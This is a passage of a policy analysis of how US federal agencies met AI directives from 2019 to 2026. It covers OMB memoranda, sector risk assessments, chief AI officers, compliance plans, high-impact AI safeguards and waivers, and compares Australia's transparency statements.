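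Other tasks took substantial work. OMB's guidance, memorandum M-24-10, had to cover nine subjects, including minimum safeguards for AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB issued it on March 28, 2024, exactly 150 days after the order. OMB had been about 15 months late with its memorandum under the 2019 order and years late with the guidance that Congress required in 2020. All three directives named OMB, so naming it cannot explain the difference.

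Two other things had changed. OMB had owed guidance on nearly the same subject since 2021, so it probably had earlier work to build on. The White House was also watching more closely, as its hiring task force met weekly at first and the AI Council met every four to six weeks. OPM, which had missed earlier tasks on AI staffing, issued its hiring memorandum and pay guidance in the months they were due.

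GSA issued the final version of its framework on June 27, 2024, five months after the January deadline. GAO still graded the task as fully implemented because it was checking whether the evidence satisfied the requirement, not whether the work was on time. So at most 12 of the 13 tasks were finished on schedule.

### What the White House counted and what outsiders could confirm

The White House published its own results at each milestone. According to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), its July fact sheet, agencies reported completing all of the 270-day actions on schedule. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) extended the claim to every action due in the first year, more than 100 in all.

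GSA's framework seems to conflict with that claim, unless the White House counted an earlier version. GAO wrote that GSA "finalized and issued" the framework in June, which suggests an earlier draft existed.

Stanford HAI set a stricter standard, marking a requirement as implemented only if it found sufficient public evidence apart from the White House fact sheets. Its *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* gives the results at two dates.

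| | Due within 90 days | Due within 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements the White House called complete | 21 | 69 |
| Requirements Stanford HAI confirmed as implemented | 11 (52%) | 49 (71%) |

The 69 were probably all the requirements that had come due, since 21 were due in the first 90 days and Stanford HAI had expected another 48 in the next 90. More than three years after Trump signed the 2019 order, Lawrence and colleagues had confirmed only five of its 11 requirements with deadlines (45%).

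An unconfirmed task may still have been done. Stanford HAI did not confirm ten of the first-stage requirements as implemented; it found eight in progress and could not verify two. The Department of Transportation, for example, was supposed to set up a working group and direct its advisory committees to study AI, but the researchers found no details beyond the fact sheet. A working group need not publish anything, so the tracker is likely to miss such tasks even when a department does them promptly.

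In other cases the White House and Stanford HAI knew the same facts but disagreed about what the task was. The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine for a study of AI and biological risks. The White House counted the task as done once the department signed the contract. Stanford HAI marked it as in progress because the Academies were still choosing a committee to write the study. Either status could be correct, depending on whether the task was to sign a contract or to get a study.

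The order's wording made some tasks easy to complete without any effect on the public. The order asked only for a proposed cloud computing rule, so Commerce satisfied it by proposing one in January 2024. Commerce proposed a companion rule on foreign resellers about three months early. Companies did not have to obey either rule until Commerce finalized it.

Stanford's researchers credited the improvement since 2019 to a clearer order, congressional hearings and requests for agency updates, and White House progress reports. At the 90-day mark, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), Deputy Chief of Staff Bruce Reed convened top officials from across the government as the AI Council. An agency that had missed its deadline would have had to explain why to the president's staff and its peers.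 Because all of these changed together, it is impossible to tell from the higher completion rate which mattered most.

### Risk assessments from "relevant" agencies

One task in the 2023 order resembled the regulatory plans of 2019. It required "the head of each agency with relevant regulatory authority over critical infrastructure", along with the heads of "relevant" sector risk management agencies, to assess how AI could endanger that infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems the country cannot safely do without, such as water, electricity and banking. The agency heads had 90 days to send their first assessments to the Secretary of Homeland Security, and had to repeat them at least once a year after that.

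The word "relevant" appears twice, but the sector agencies had little doubt about whether it applied to them. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and assigns each at least one lead agency, known as its sector risk management agency. For example, the Treasury leads on financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency on water. The government had published these assignments long before the order, and a January 2021 law gave these agencies a general duty to assess risks in their sectors.

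The lead agencies submitted all the assessments, including those for sectors with two leads. GAO's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) examined 17 of them, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for elections, a subsector of government facilities. They came from nine agencies: Homeland Security, six other departments (Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Health, Transportation and the Treasury), the Environmental Protection Agency and GSA.

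None of the 17 assessments was complete. GAO looked for six elements that it considered necessary for judging risks and dealing with them.

| Element | Assessments that fully covered it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| How the agency made the assessment | 15 of 17 | Two gave only part of this |
| How the sector uses or could use AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| What could go wrong | 0 of 17 | All but one left out how likely the harm was |
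| How serious each risk is | 0 of 17 | None combined the likelihood of harm with its size |
| Ways to reduce the risks | 16 of 17 | One gave none |
| Which measure addresses which risk | 0 of 17 | Seven did this in part, ten not at all |

Across all 17 assessments, agencies fully covered 48 of the 102 elements (47%). The missing parts are the ones a reader would need to set priorities. For example, a power company may know that AI could help attackers and could also make its own equipment malfunction, but it cannot decide which to prepare for first without estimates of how likely each is and how much damage it would do.

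Lead agencies gave GAO three reasons. They had only 90 days, which they called a significant challenge. AI was changing quickly, and they had little data on how their sectors used it. Most of them had also followed a Department of Homeland Security template that did not cover everything GAO looked for.

The template probably accounts for much of the pattern. It left out how likely each risk was, how serious it was, and which measure addressed which risk. No assessment fully covered any of these three elements, while nearly every agency supplied the parts the template included. That the agencies did well and badly on the same parts suggests a common cause, so it would be a mistake to treat the 17 incomplete assessments as separate failures.

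Agencies' deadlines in the 2019 and 2020 orders had depended on another office issuing its instructions first. In 2023 the 90-day deadline ran from the date of the order. Homeland Security had to produce its template within that time, and agencies filed whether or not the template was good. The fixed deadline got the assessments in on time but may have made them worse. Carpenter and Grimmer had found a similar effect in hurried drug reviews.

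A public list of leads identified the "relevant" agencies for about half of the assignment, but there was no such list for the other half, agencies with "relevant regulatory authority". The Department of the Interior, for instance, regulates offshore oil drilling but is not among the nine sector leads. The order only "encouraged" independent regulators to contribute. Homeland Security said some of them had also completed assessments, but GAO audited only the sector leads and did not count how many other regulators should have filed.

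We also cannot credit the 17 filings to the list alone. The agencies had a fixed deadline, one recipient waiting for the documents, and a White House that had promised to announce the results. The 2019 plans lacked a public list, and they also came due under a president who had not asked for them. The comparison does show that a directive can address agencies by description and still get a response from all of them, if the description points to an existing list.

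The assessments did have some effect. CISA, Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency, analyzed them together, and the department used the analysis to write voluntary safety guidelines for infrastructure operators in April 2024.

The case also shows what the trackers could miss. In January 2024 the White House called the assessments complete. That June, Stanford HAI still listed the task as "in progress" because it could find public evidence only from the Department of Energy, and it noted that secrecy probably kept more from being published. GAO, which could read the documents, confirmed that agencies had filed them all. Neither the White House nor Stanford could show that every assessment, though filed, was incomplete.

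### After Trump revoked the order

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, days before the second round of sector assessments was due. Homeland Security had told GAO that agencies would finish that round by the end of the month. GAO has not reported whether any did.

The department had also agreed to fix its template and set itself a target of March 31, 2025. GAO still listed the recommendation as open in February 2026, and the target had moved to March 31, 2027. In March 2025 Trump had ordered a review of federal policy on preparedness and infrastructure, and the department had paused work under the memorandum that set out the sector leads' current duties. It did not expect guidance from the review until June 2026 and said it would need more time after that to act on it. A named office had accepted a clear task but delayed it by two years because the policy around it was changing.

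Some of the order's deadlines had not arrived when Trump revoked it. The longest, 540 days, would have ended in April 2025. Other deadlines fell between the White House's last progress claim and the revocation. For example, the president's national security adviser and the OMB Director had until about December 22, 2024 to coordinate agencies' steps toward making the infrastructure guidelines mandatory. Stanford HAI last updated its tracker in June 2024, so it contains no results for these deadlines.

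Tasks that had already produced a running program did better. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation, ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power. By August 2026, 13 agencies and 28 companies and other private contributors had supplied resources, and more than 600 research teams had used them. A screening framework for makers of synthetic DNA, which OSTP issued under the order in April 2024, still applied to federally funded research in 2026. Both had users or funding rules that sustained them, whereas the yearly risk assessments depended on an instruction that no longer existed.

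Trump replaced some of the old tasks with new ones for named offices. His order of January 23, 2025 (reproduced by CustomsMobile) gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden's two memoranda on using and buying AI. OMB issued the replacements on April 3, about ten days late. The same order gave a group of White House advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, which the White House published on July 23, a day late.

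### The Action Plan: leads without dates

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) covers innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Many of its proposals begin with "Led by" and the name of an agency, but few have a date. It calls its contents "recommended policy actions", while Biden's order used "shall". An agency that ignores a recommendation is not disobeying the president as it would be if it ignored an order. The two documents therefore differ in how binding they are as well as in their deadlines.

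The nonprofit Partnership on AI raised the same difficulty soon after the plan's publication. Its *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* noted that the executive orders issued alongside the plan set out who must act and when, but that it was unclear how agencies would carry out much of the plan itself. The *Provision and Timeline Tracker* (2025) from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists each provision's lead, supporting agencies and the type of action required.

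The most thorough check of results is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. It counts 103 recommendations and grades each on public evidence as of August 27, 2026, thirteen months after the plan came out.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies completed a public product | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
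| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The 7% isn't directly comparable to the 71% that Stanford HAI confirmed for Biden's order after six months. Stanford was grading tasks that had come due, many of which called for a report, a guideline or a proposed rule. The Action Plan includes recommendations to expand the power grid and build a market for computing power, which no agency could finish in a year. The Wilson Center found that departments did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and less well on those that needed construction, money from Congress, agreement with companies or foreign governments, or sustained coordination among agencies. GAO had chosen its 13 tasks from the easier kinds of work.

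The totals do not separate recommendations that name a lead from those that don't. Combining the Wilson Center's grades with CSET's list of leads would allow that comparison. Because few of the recommendations have deadlines, it would come closer than most studies to isolating the effect of naming an office.

The comparison can be narrowed to actions that concern risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* identifies the parts of the plan most relevant to safety, including model evaluations, biosecurity and security by design. The Wilson Center reports results for four recommendations in or near these areas.

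| Recommendation | Lead in the plan | Public result by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate advanced AI models for national security risks | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in Commerce | Several published evaluations |
| Write security standards for AI data centers | Several national security bodies and NIST, together | NIST published a first draft on threats and basic precautions |
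| Help DNA suppliers share information about suspicious customers | OSTP | None found |
| Enforce DNA screening rules for federally funded laboratories | None | No replacement for the 2024 framework |

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Wilson Center acknowledges that some of the biosecurity work may be secret. Still, the two biosecurity recommendations had the same outcome, although only one had a named lead.

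CAISI had advantages that OSTP lacked. It grew out of the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up in 2023 to support Biden's order, so it was already testing models when the plan appeared. It published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. Chinese developers often let anyone download such models, so CAISI could test them without much help from other agencies or the companies. Like NIST in 2019, it was doing work it already did. It is less clear whether the evaluations have been effective, since the Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use them in buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

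OSTP depended on others to complete its task. A customer who wants a dangerous DNA sequence can order pieces of it from several companies so that none of them sees the whole sequence, and the companies can detect this only by sharing information. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* considers a shared database that would solve this problem, but expects that Congress would have to fund it. OSTP could convene a meeting without new funds, but the Wilson Center found no sign that OSTP had set up any system for sharing information.

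OSTP's priorities may matter more than its resources. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee held a hearing on the plan in January 2026, and its *AI Action Plan Hearing Charter* (2026) includes a question about how OSTP was coordinating the agencies. Michael Kratsios, who runs OSTP, testified that the White House was coordinating the work across the government, and summed up the plan as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology. None of these is about managing the risks of AI. An office that leads several tasks without deadlines can leave the ones it cares about least until last, and nobody can show that it is late.

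The plan produced results elsewhere. GovCIO's *One Year Later* describes recommendations that had become working programs, and the Wilson Center singles out GSA, which gave agencies new ways to buy commercial AI. But GAO found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from the AI they bought. GSA had carried out the recommendation by setting up the buying program, but there was little evidence yet that agencies were buying better systems.

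An agency that a plan names as lead can also lose the work to other agencies. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 assigned the benchmark for AI's hacking abilities to three other departments. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, the order did not mention CAISI, although CAISI had been testing models since the Biden administration. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, reported that the White House's approach to security weaknesses had departed from the plan. The benchmark has a 60-day deadline, which the plan's evaluations never had, but the order makes the process classified, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the three departments finished on time than to look up CAISI's reports.

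### Short deadlines for challenging state laws

The Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award funds. It named OMB as the lead but set no deadline. Trump's Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, also aimed to limit state regulation of AI, and it gave most of the work to named officials with 30 or 90 days to act.

| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline | Public result |
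|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Attorney General | 30 days (January 2026) | Created in January 2026 |
| Publish an evaluation that identifies burdensome state laws | Secretary of Commerce | 90 days (March 2026) | No finished evaluation in the Wilson Center's audit |
| Explain how federal consumer protection law applies to AI | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | 90 days (March 2026) | Not covered by the audit |
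| Draft a proposal for a national law that overrides some state laws | Two White House advisers | None | Proposal to Congress in March 2026 |

The Justice Department created its task force in the month it was due. This was an easy assignment, since an attorney general can set up a unit by signing a memorandum. Commerce had to review the laws of 50 states and say publicly which ones the administration objected to. The Wilson Center says the order created a process for identifying such laws, but does not mention a completed list. This suggests that Commerce started the work, but leaves open whether it finished on time.

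The two advisers had no deadline but produced their proposal within about three months. The administration's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence recommended that Congress set a national standard that would override some state laws while leaving states their powers over child protection, zoning and their own purchases of AI. The president wanted that law, and his own advisers wrote the proposal. One of them, OSTP's director, had still not delivered the DNA-screening work that the plan had given his office eight months earlier.

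## One named official in every agency

Each agency has to manage the AI systems it runs, whichever office leads AI policy for the whole government. Since 2020 the White House has told agencies to put particular officials in charge of that work. This changes who answers for the work inside each agency, but the agencies still do it in parallel.

### Responsible officials, 2020 to 2023

The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020) gave each agency 30 days to name the "responsible official(s)" who would coordinate its work on the order's principles. Their few duties were to work with the agency's data governance body, take part in interagency groups, and approve the agency's plans to fix or retire AI systems. The order did not set a minimum rank for these officials, require knowledge of AI, or make agencies publish their names.

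According to GAO, all 23 large civilian agencies had designated at least one responsible official by September 2023, for a total of 29. The agencies included the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the order exempted. GAO checked more than two and a half years after the deadline, so its finding does not show how many agencies were on time.

| Post held by the responsible official | Number |
|---|---|
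| Chief technology officer | 7 |
| Chief data officer | 5 |
| Director | 2 |
| Other posts, such as chief scientist, senior program manager and senior counsel | 15 |

Eighteen agencies chose one official, four chose two, and the Department of Justice chose three. If shared responsibility stalls work, the agencies that divided the role should have done worse. GAO's grades for the plans to fix or retire systems allow a rough check. Among the 20 agencies with AI uses, two of the four that divided the role had a full plan, as did eight of the 16 with a single official, which is half of each group.

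The official's other job may have mattered more. Thirteen of the 20 agencies had given the role to a chief technology, data or information officer, sometimes alongside a colleague, and only four of those 13 (31%) had a full plan. Six of the other seven (86%) had one, including Energy, where a senior program manager held the role. If posts and plans were unrelated, a gap this large in this direction would appear about 3% of the time. That figure overstates the evidence, because 29 job titles can be grouped in many ways and this grouping stood out only after the results were known. The gap would make sense, though, if chief officers had less time to spare.

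### The chief AI officer

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, replaced the responsible officials with chief AI officers, as President Biden's 2023 order required. Each agency head had to designate one by May 27, 2024. The officer had "primary responsibility" for carrying out the memorandum on the head's behalf. OMB listed 21 duties for the officer, including advising the agency's leaders, keeping the AI use case inventory, writing a compliance plan, running a risk management program, and setting up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules. Only the officer could waive a safeguard for a particular system.

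OMB also set a minimum rank for the official, which at CFO Act agencies was senior executive. An agency could choose someone who already had another job, but only if they had significant expertise in AI.

Most of the 21 duties involved people who did not report to the officer, such as the heads of budget, purchasing and privacy. To address this, OMB required each CFO Act agency to have a governance board, with the deputy secretary as chair and the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The full board had to meet at least twice a year. An officer who could not get an answer from the purchasing office could raise the matter there with the deputy secretary, who outranked them both.

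Every agency then had 180 days, until September 24, 2024, to send OMB a compliance plan and post it online. Agencies without AI had to file a statement too, which closed a gap in the 2020 order. OMB promised a template for the plans and required new ones every two years until 2036.

President Trump's OMB kept nearly all of this structure in M-25-21, the April 2025 memorandum that replaced M-24-10. Agencies still needed a chief AI officer, an inventory and a compliance plan, and CFO Act agencies still needed a governance board with the same chair and vice-chair. OMB shortened the chief AI officer's list of duties to ten, though one has five parts, and lowered the officer's minimum rank at smaller agencies by one grade. It described the officer as someone to "champion their agency's AI goals".

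M-24-10 required the chief AI officer or an advisory board to independently evaluate risky systems, as Langevin (2026) explains in *Who Governs Government AI?*. Under M-25-21, anyone in the agency who did not help develop the system can do the review. The officer must make sure that a review process exists, so they have less reason to know whether each review was any good.

### Who got the job

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies operate, worked with Stanford researchers to check the results of M-24-10. In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) looked for a chief AI officer and a compliance plan at 266 agencies and sub-agencies. They checked agency websites, the White House's AI.gov and general search engines, as a member of the public might, and counted what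 they found by October 20, 2024.

| Agencies | Number | Officer publicly named | Plan or statement of no AI use published |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFO Act agencies | 24 | 24 (100%) | 24 (100%) |
| Other agencies with at least 1,000 employees | 11 | 9 (82%) | 6 (55%) |
| All agencies and sub-agencies | 266 | 80 (30%) | 55 (21%) |

The bottom row understates compliance. M-24-10 required agencies to give the officer's name to OMB, not to the public, so the 30% measures public disclosure. OMB also did not specify whether a bureau inside a department needed its own compliance plan, and it was not entirely clear whether the bureau needed its own officer. The same question had come up with the inventories two years earlier. If a department's response is counted for all its bureaus, 76% of agencies had publicly named an officer and 64% (55 of 86) had published a plan or statement.

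A gap remained between large and small agencies. Of the 51 smaller agencies (86 minus the 35 large ones), 25 (49%) had responded. But that was a big change from 2022, when none of the 56 agencies outside the CFO Act had posted an inventory. In 2024, half of the 62 agencies outside the Act published something. However, the 2022 and 2024 lists of agencies differ, and 13 of the 55 documents were statements that the agency had no AI, which take little work to write.

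Wang and colleagues compare the 86% of large agencies that responded with the 12% of agencies that posted regulatory plans under the 2019 order. This overstates the improvement, because the 12% includes the independent regulators and the 86% covers only the biggest agencies. The improvement is still large when the 2019 figure is limited to large civilian agencies, of which five of 18 (28%) had posted a regulatory plan, compared with all 24 CFO Act agencies in 2024. Five of those 24 were several weeks late.

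Of the 80 chief AI officers the researchers identified, 71 (89%) also held another post, most often chief information officer (29%) or chief data officer (15%). The Justice Department was the only agency to appoint someone from outside government, a professor of computer science and public affairs. Forty-five of the 80 had worked in technology outside government, but fewer had worked on AI. One officer told the researchers there was too little knowledge of AI even on the council of chief AI officers.

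In the researchers' anonymous interviews, some officers said that knowing their agency's systems and people as insiders helped them meet short deadlines, and that a small agency may not have enough AI work for a full-time post. Officers at larger agencies saw advantages in a dedicated job, since questions from Congress, auditors and journalists took up much of their time.

Few chief AI officers had dedicated funding. In their 2025 budget requests, only 18 agencies and sub-agencies explicitly asked for funds for the officer, and only 20 asked for supporting staff. Outside the Department of Defense, the requests for these offices averaged $270,000, roughly the cost of one or two senior employees, and no request for staff exceeded nine people. Commerce called AI governance "broadly unfunded" in its compliance plan. Montjoy and O'Toole found that agencies tend to give low priority to specific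 mandates that come without new money, as this one did.

### What the plans contained

The researchers reconstructed OMB's template from phrases that several agencies had copied into their plans, then scored the 42 plans on 18 items. Agencies did much better at stating that something existed than at explaining how it would work.

| What the plan contained | Plans (of 42) |
|---|---|
| Mention of an internal AI governance body | 37 (88%) |
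| How the body was organized | 33 (79%) |
| What the body was supposed to achieve | 32 (76%) |
| How it would achieve that | 14 (33%) |
| Guidance for staff on generative AI | 25 (60%) |
| Safeguards on generative AI | 14 (33%) |
| How the agency applied those safeguards | 9 (21%) |

Thirty-one agencies described how they would collect AI uses from all their offices, which might have prevented the SBA's mistake of asking only one office. Only 15 had a procedure for collecting the uses they were allowed to leave out of the inventory. Without such a procedure, nobody can check whether an agency left a system out for a good reason or forgot about it.

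Eighteen of the 42 plans came from agencies outside the CFO Act, which were not required to have a governance body, yet 13 of these agencies said they were setting one up. Some were giving the job to an existing committee, and some may have wanted a board anyway. But OMB's template asked about the body, which probably encouraged agencies to set one up. Homeland Security's template similarly influenced the risk assessments for critical infrastructure.

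Wang and colleagues say they measured formal compliance and could not assess whether it was effective. They also warn of "compliance theater", in which officers spend their time meeting short deadlines instead of leading.

### The second round of plans

M-25-21 required new compliance plans by September 30, 2025, and an AI strategy from each CFO Act agency by the same date. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reported finding roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies. The reporters found neither document at nine CFO Act agencies and only a strategy at two others, Agriculture and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That leaves about 13 of 24 CFO Act agencies (54%) with a plan, compared with 19 by the 2024 deadline and all 24 a few weeks after it.

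Part of this drop may be temporary or result from how reporters searched. A government shutdown began the day after the deadline, and NASA and Justice mentioned it when reporters asked for their documents. Justice and Defense said they would post theirs later. Reporters on a news deadline may also have missed plans that a research team would have found. Still, a new legal duty with a deadline and an officer in charge did not produce the near-complete response of the year before.

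The plans that did appear had changed little. Agencies reported the same obstacles as in 2024, such as poor data, old equipment and a shortage of skilled staff, and Energy described some of them in almost the same words as before. A few agencies had made progress. Homeland Security had finished a risk management framework it had promised the year before, Energy had a working group and a checklist for deciding which uses were high-impact, and Transportation had a central system for tracking those decisions. Labor had a form for assessing the impact of each use.

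Other agencies had not finished the basic procedures. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still writing its waiver policy, according to Langevin. She argues that M-25-21 leaves agencies to design their own procedures, so the results depend on how many skilled people each agency has rather than on how dangerous its systems are. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, also expect that the administration's focus on faster adoption may produce uneven results across agencies.

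### The deadline for high-impact AI

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put safeguards on their high-impact AI or stop using it. Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if decisions about people's rights or safety are largely based on it. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way to appeal. This deadline tests the chief AI officer better than the plans did, because it requires the agency to change how it runs its systems.

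For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with their public inventories.

| Agency | Public result in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard entries for 90 uses; retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use complied |
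| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had safeguards, but listed the monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one of three uses; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; another, already in operation, lacked some safeguards |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels |
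| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SBA | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Commerce, Health, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory |

Veterans Affairs provides the best evidence of an effect. It had far more high-impact uses than the other agencies in the table, including tools that help doctors read breast exams and colonoscopy results, and it took four uses out of operation. The safeguards were meant to cause changes like this, but the department did not say whether it withdrew the four because they failed a test or to avoid the paperwork.

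Homeland Security is a counterexample. Its 2025 plan described a chief AI officer, a senior AI official in each component, and a risk framework, which made it one of the best-organized agencies on paper. But it did not publish an updated inventory in time, so the public could not check whether Mobile Fortify, its app that lets agents photograph people and match their faces against a database, had the required safeguards. A partial shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, since agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

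### Why there are almost no waivers

An officer can waive a safeguard if it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. Langevin considers this test more permissive than Biden's, but FedScoop quotes the same two grounds from the March 2024 memorandum. Agencies barely used waivers under either version. Seventeen of the 20 plans from 2025 covered waivers, though the Securities and Exchange Commission said only that it planned to develop a process. None of the 20 reported an approved waiver. The National Archives let its officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

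By April 2026 the Department of Energy had a waiver for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department's officer had waived the tool's independent review, but the department did not need the waiver because it had classified the tool as not high-impact.

Agencies can avoid the safeguards more easily by reclassifying a use as not high-impact than by granting a waiver, so the scarcity of waivers does not show that systems meet the safeguards. To grant a waiver, the chief AI officer must write a risk assessment of the specific system, report to OMB within 30 days, and recertify the waiver every year. The officer cannot delegate this decision, but another official can decide to reclassify a use. If OMB presumes that the use is high-impact, that official must notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the reasoning only if it asks.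 Agencies must publish a summary for both waivers and reclassifications.

Some reclassifications are probably right. The Energy Department's two were general-purpose Microsoft assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a document assistant is unlikely to be the principal basis for decisions about people's rights. Hiring software is a harder case. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* explains that agencies must treat presumed uses as high-impact unless they determine that the use does not fit OMB's definition. FedScoop reported that OPM told agencies in August 2026 that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants likely falls outside the high-impact category. If agencies follow that advice, compliance rates could rise without any change to the software.

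A chief AI officer can overrule a classification at any time, one of the few powers with which the officer could make a difference that a template can't. The SBA, which had reported no high-impact uses in April, is an example of this check being weak. In September 2026 its inspector general called for better classification of high-impact uses and said the agency needed an AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). All 24 CFO Act agencies, including the SBA, had mentioned such a body in their 2024 plans.

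### Officers who leave

The official who fills a post named in a directive has to stay long enough to learn the work. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was also serving as a chief AI officer and running a technology unit at GSA when he decided to leave government at the end of August 2026, according to FEDmanager's *Federal CIO Ranks See Major Shake-Up*. OPM's 2025 plan listed an acting chief AI officer because the previous officer had left. The State Department's officer became acting chief in January 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's profile.

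Outsiders also find it harder to learn who holds the post. In 2024 the White House listed 69 agencies' officers and plans on AI.gov, but it later removed the list of officers. Trade publications now compile their own lists, such as GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. Agencies must tell OMB when the officer changes, so OMB may know who is responsible even when the public does not.

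Chief AI officers have also lost staff. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) describes how agencies offered incentives to resign or retire, laid people off, dismissed recent hires and restricted new hiring during 2025. These cuts can leave the officers without enough reviewers for the human oversight of high-impact AI that M-25-21 requires. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture considers such oversight unworkable after the cuts.

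### Officer, template or attention

The main evidence for chief AI officers is the jump in compliance between 2022 and 2024, but agencies also got other support and oversight in those years. OMB gave them a template, a standard web address for their documents and a deadline counted from the date of the memorandum. The White House published a central list and convened senior officials to ask about progress. Comparing three moments when the large agencies all had, or were supposed to have, someone in charge helps separate the officer's effect from the effects of the other changes.

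| When | Person in charge | Other conditions | Large agencies with the required plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Responsible official or officials | No duty to publish the plan | 10 of 20 |
| October 2024 | Chief AI officer | OMB template, duty to publish, White House list and progress checks | 24 of 24 |
| Autumn 2025 | Chief AI officer | OMB template and duty to publish, but staff cuts, turnover and a shutdown | About 13 of 24 |

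The results from 2023 and 2025 show that having someone in charge was not enough. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of agencies with a plan fell by almost half, although the memorandum still required the same post at the same agencies. The template did not prevent the fall either. The main changes were in attention, staffing and the people who held the post.

The comparison is less useful for judging the change from 2020's responsible officials to chief AI officers. The 2023 plans had to set out how the agency would fix or retire particular systems, which is harder than describing a governance board, so an agency could have written a good 2024 plan without being able to write a good 2023 one. Turnover also complicates the 2025 result, because if an agency missed the deadline because its officer had just left, that is evidence that the officer mattered.

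The template's influence is easier to see because agencies copied its headings and sometimes its sentences, and they answered its questions. That explains why so many plans covered the same subjects, but not why they were filed on time. Agencies outside the CFO Act with 1,000 or more employees had the same template and deadline as the CFO Act agencies, and nine of the 11 had publicly named an officer, yet only three responded on time. As with the inventories, the CFO Act agencies' larger staffs and closer oversight by OMB seem to explain the gap better than anything in the wording.

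### Australia's accountable officials

Australia used a similar approach with fewer requirements. Its Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which sets technology policy for the national government, released a policy in August 2024 that required agencies to appoint an accountable official for AI and to publish a transparency statement by February 2025. In the statement, an agency explains how it uses AI and manages the risks. The policy has no equivalent of the public US inventories.

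In the first independent check, researchers searched the websites of 224 agencies about six months after the deadline. *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* (The Conversation, 2025) gives their early results. The researchers easily found a statement at only 29 agencies (13%), and a deeper search brought the total to 101 (45%). They concluded that the policy was not working.

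DTA (2026) reported in March that all 94 agencies subject to the requirement had published a statement, and that 20 others had done so voluntarily. Both this count and the researchers' can be correct, because the researchers searched many more agencies than the policy covered. If no more than 20 of the 101 statements they found were voluntary, then at least 81 of the 94 covered agencies (86%) had complied by the time of the search. The 45% figure, like the 12% figure for US regulatory plans, is a share of a total that includes agencies the policy did not cover, but the DTA, unlike OSTP, published the number of covered agencies.

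The DTA's 100% figure came 13 months after the deadline, so it does not show how many agencies were on time. It also measures only whether agencies published a statement. The research center ADM+S reported in *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) that many agencies' statements were hard to find or not very informative. A month later the DTA put all the statements in one public register. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) has since provided a dataset of 101 statements for other researchers to study.

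Nobody outside the Australian government can make a similar count of the accountable officials. Agencies do not have to publish who their official is, as the law firm Mallesons points out in its *AI transparency in government leaderboard*. Most agencies state that they have internal arrangements for governing AI, but some that already use AI were still working them out. The DTA briefs the officials regularly, and the quality of the statements is one of the main subjects, so the officials do face questions, although not in public.

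Australia has since gone further than the United States in one respect. The DTA revised its policy in December 2025, and its *Standard for AI transparency statements* refers to a separate accountability standard that covers "accountable use case owners" and registers of uses as well as the accountable officials. When each use has an owner, an agency can trace a faulty system to a person who knows it.

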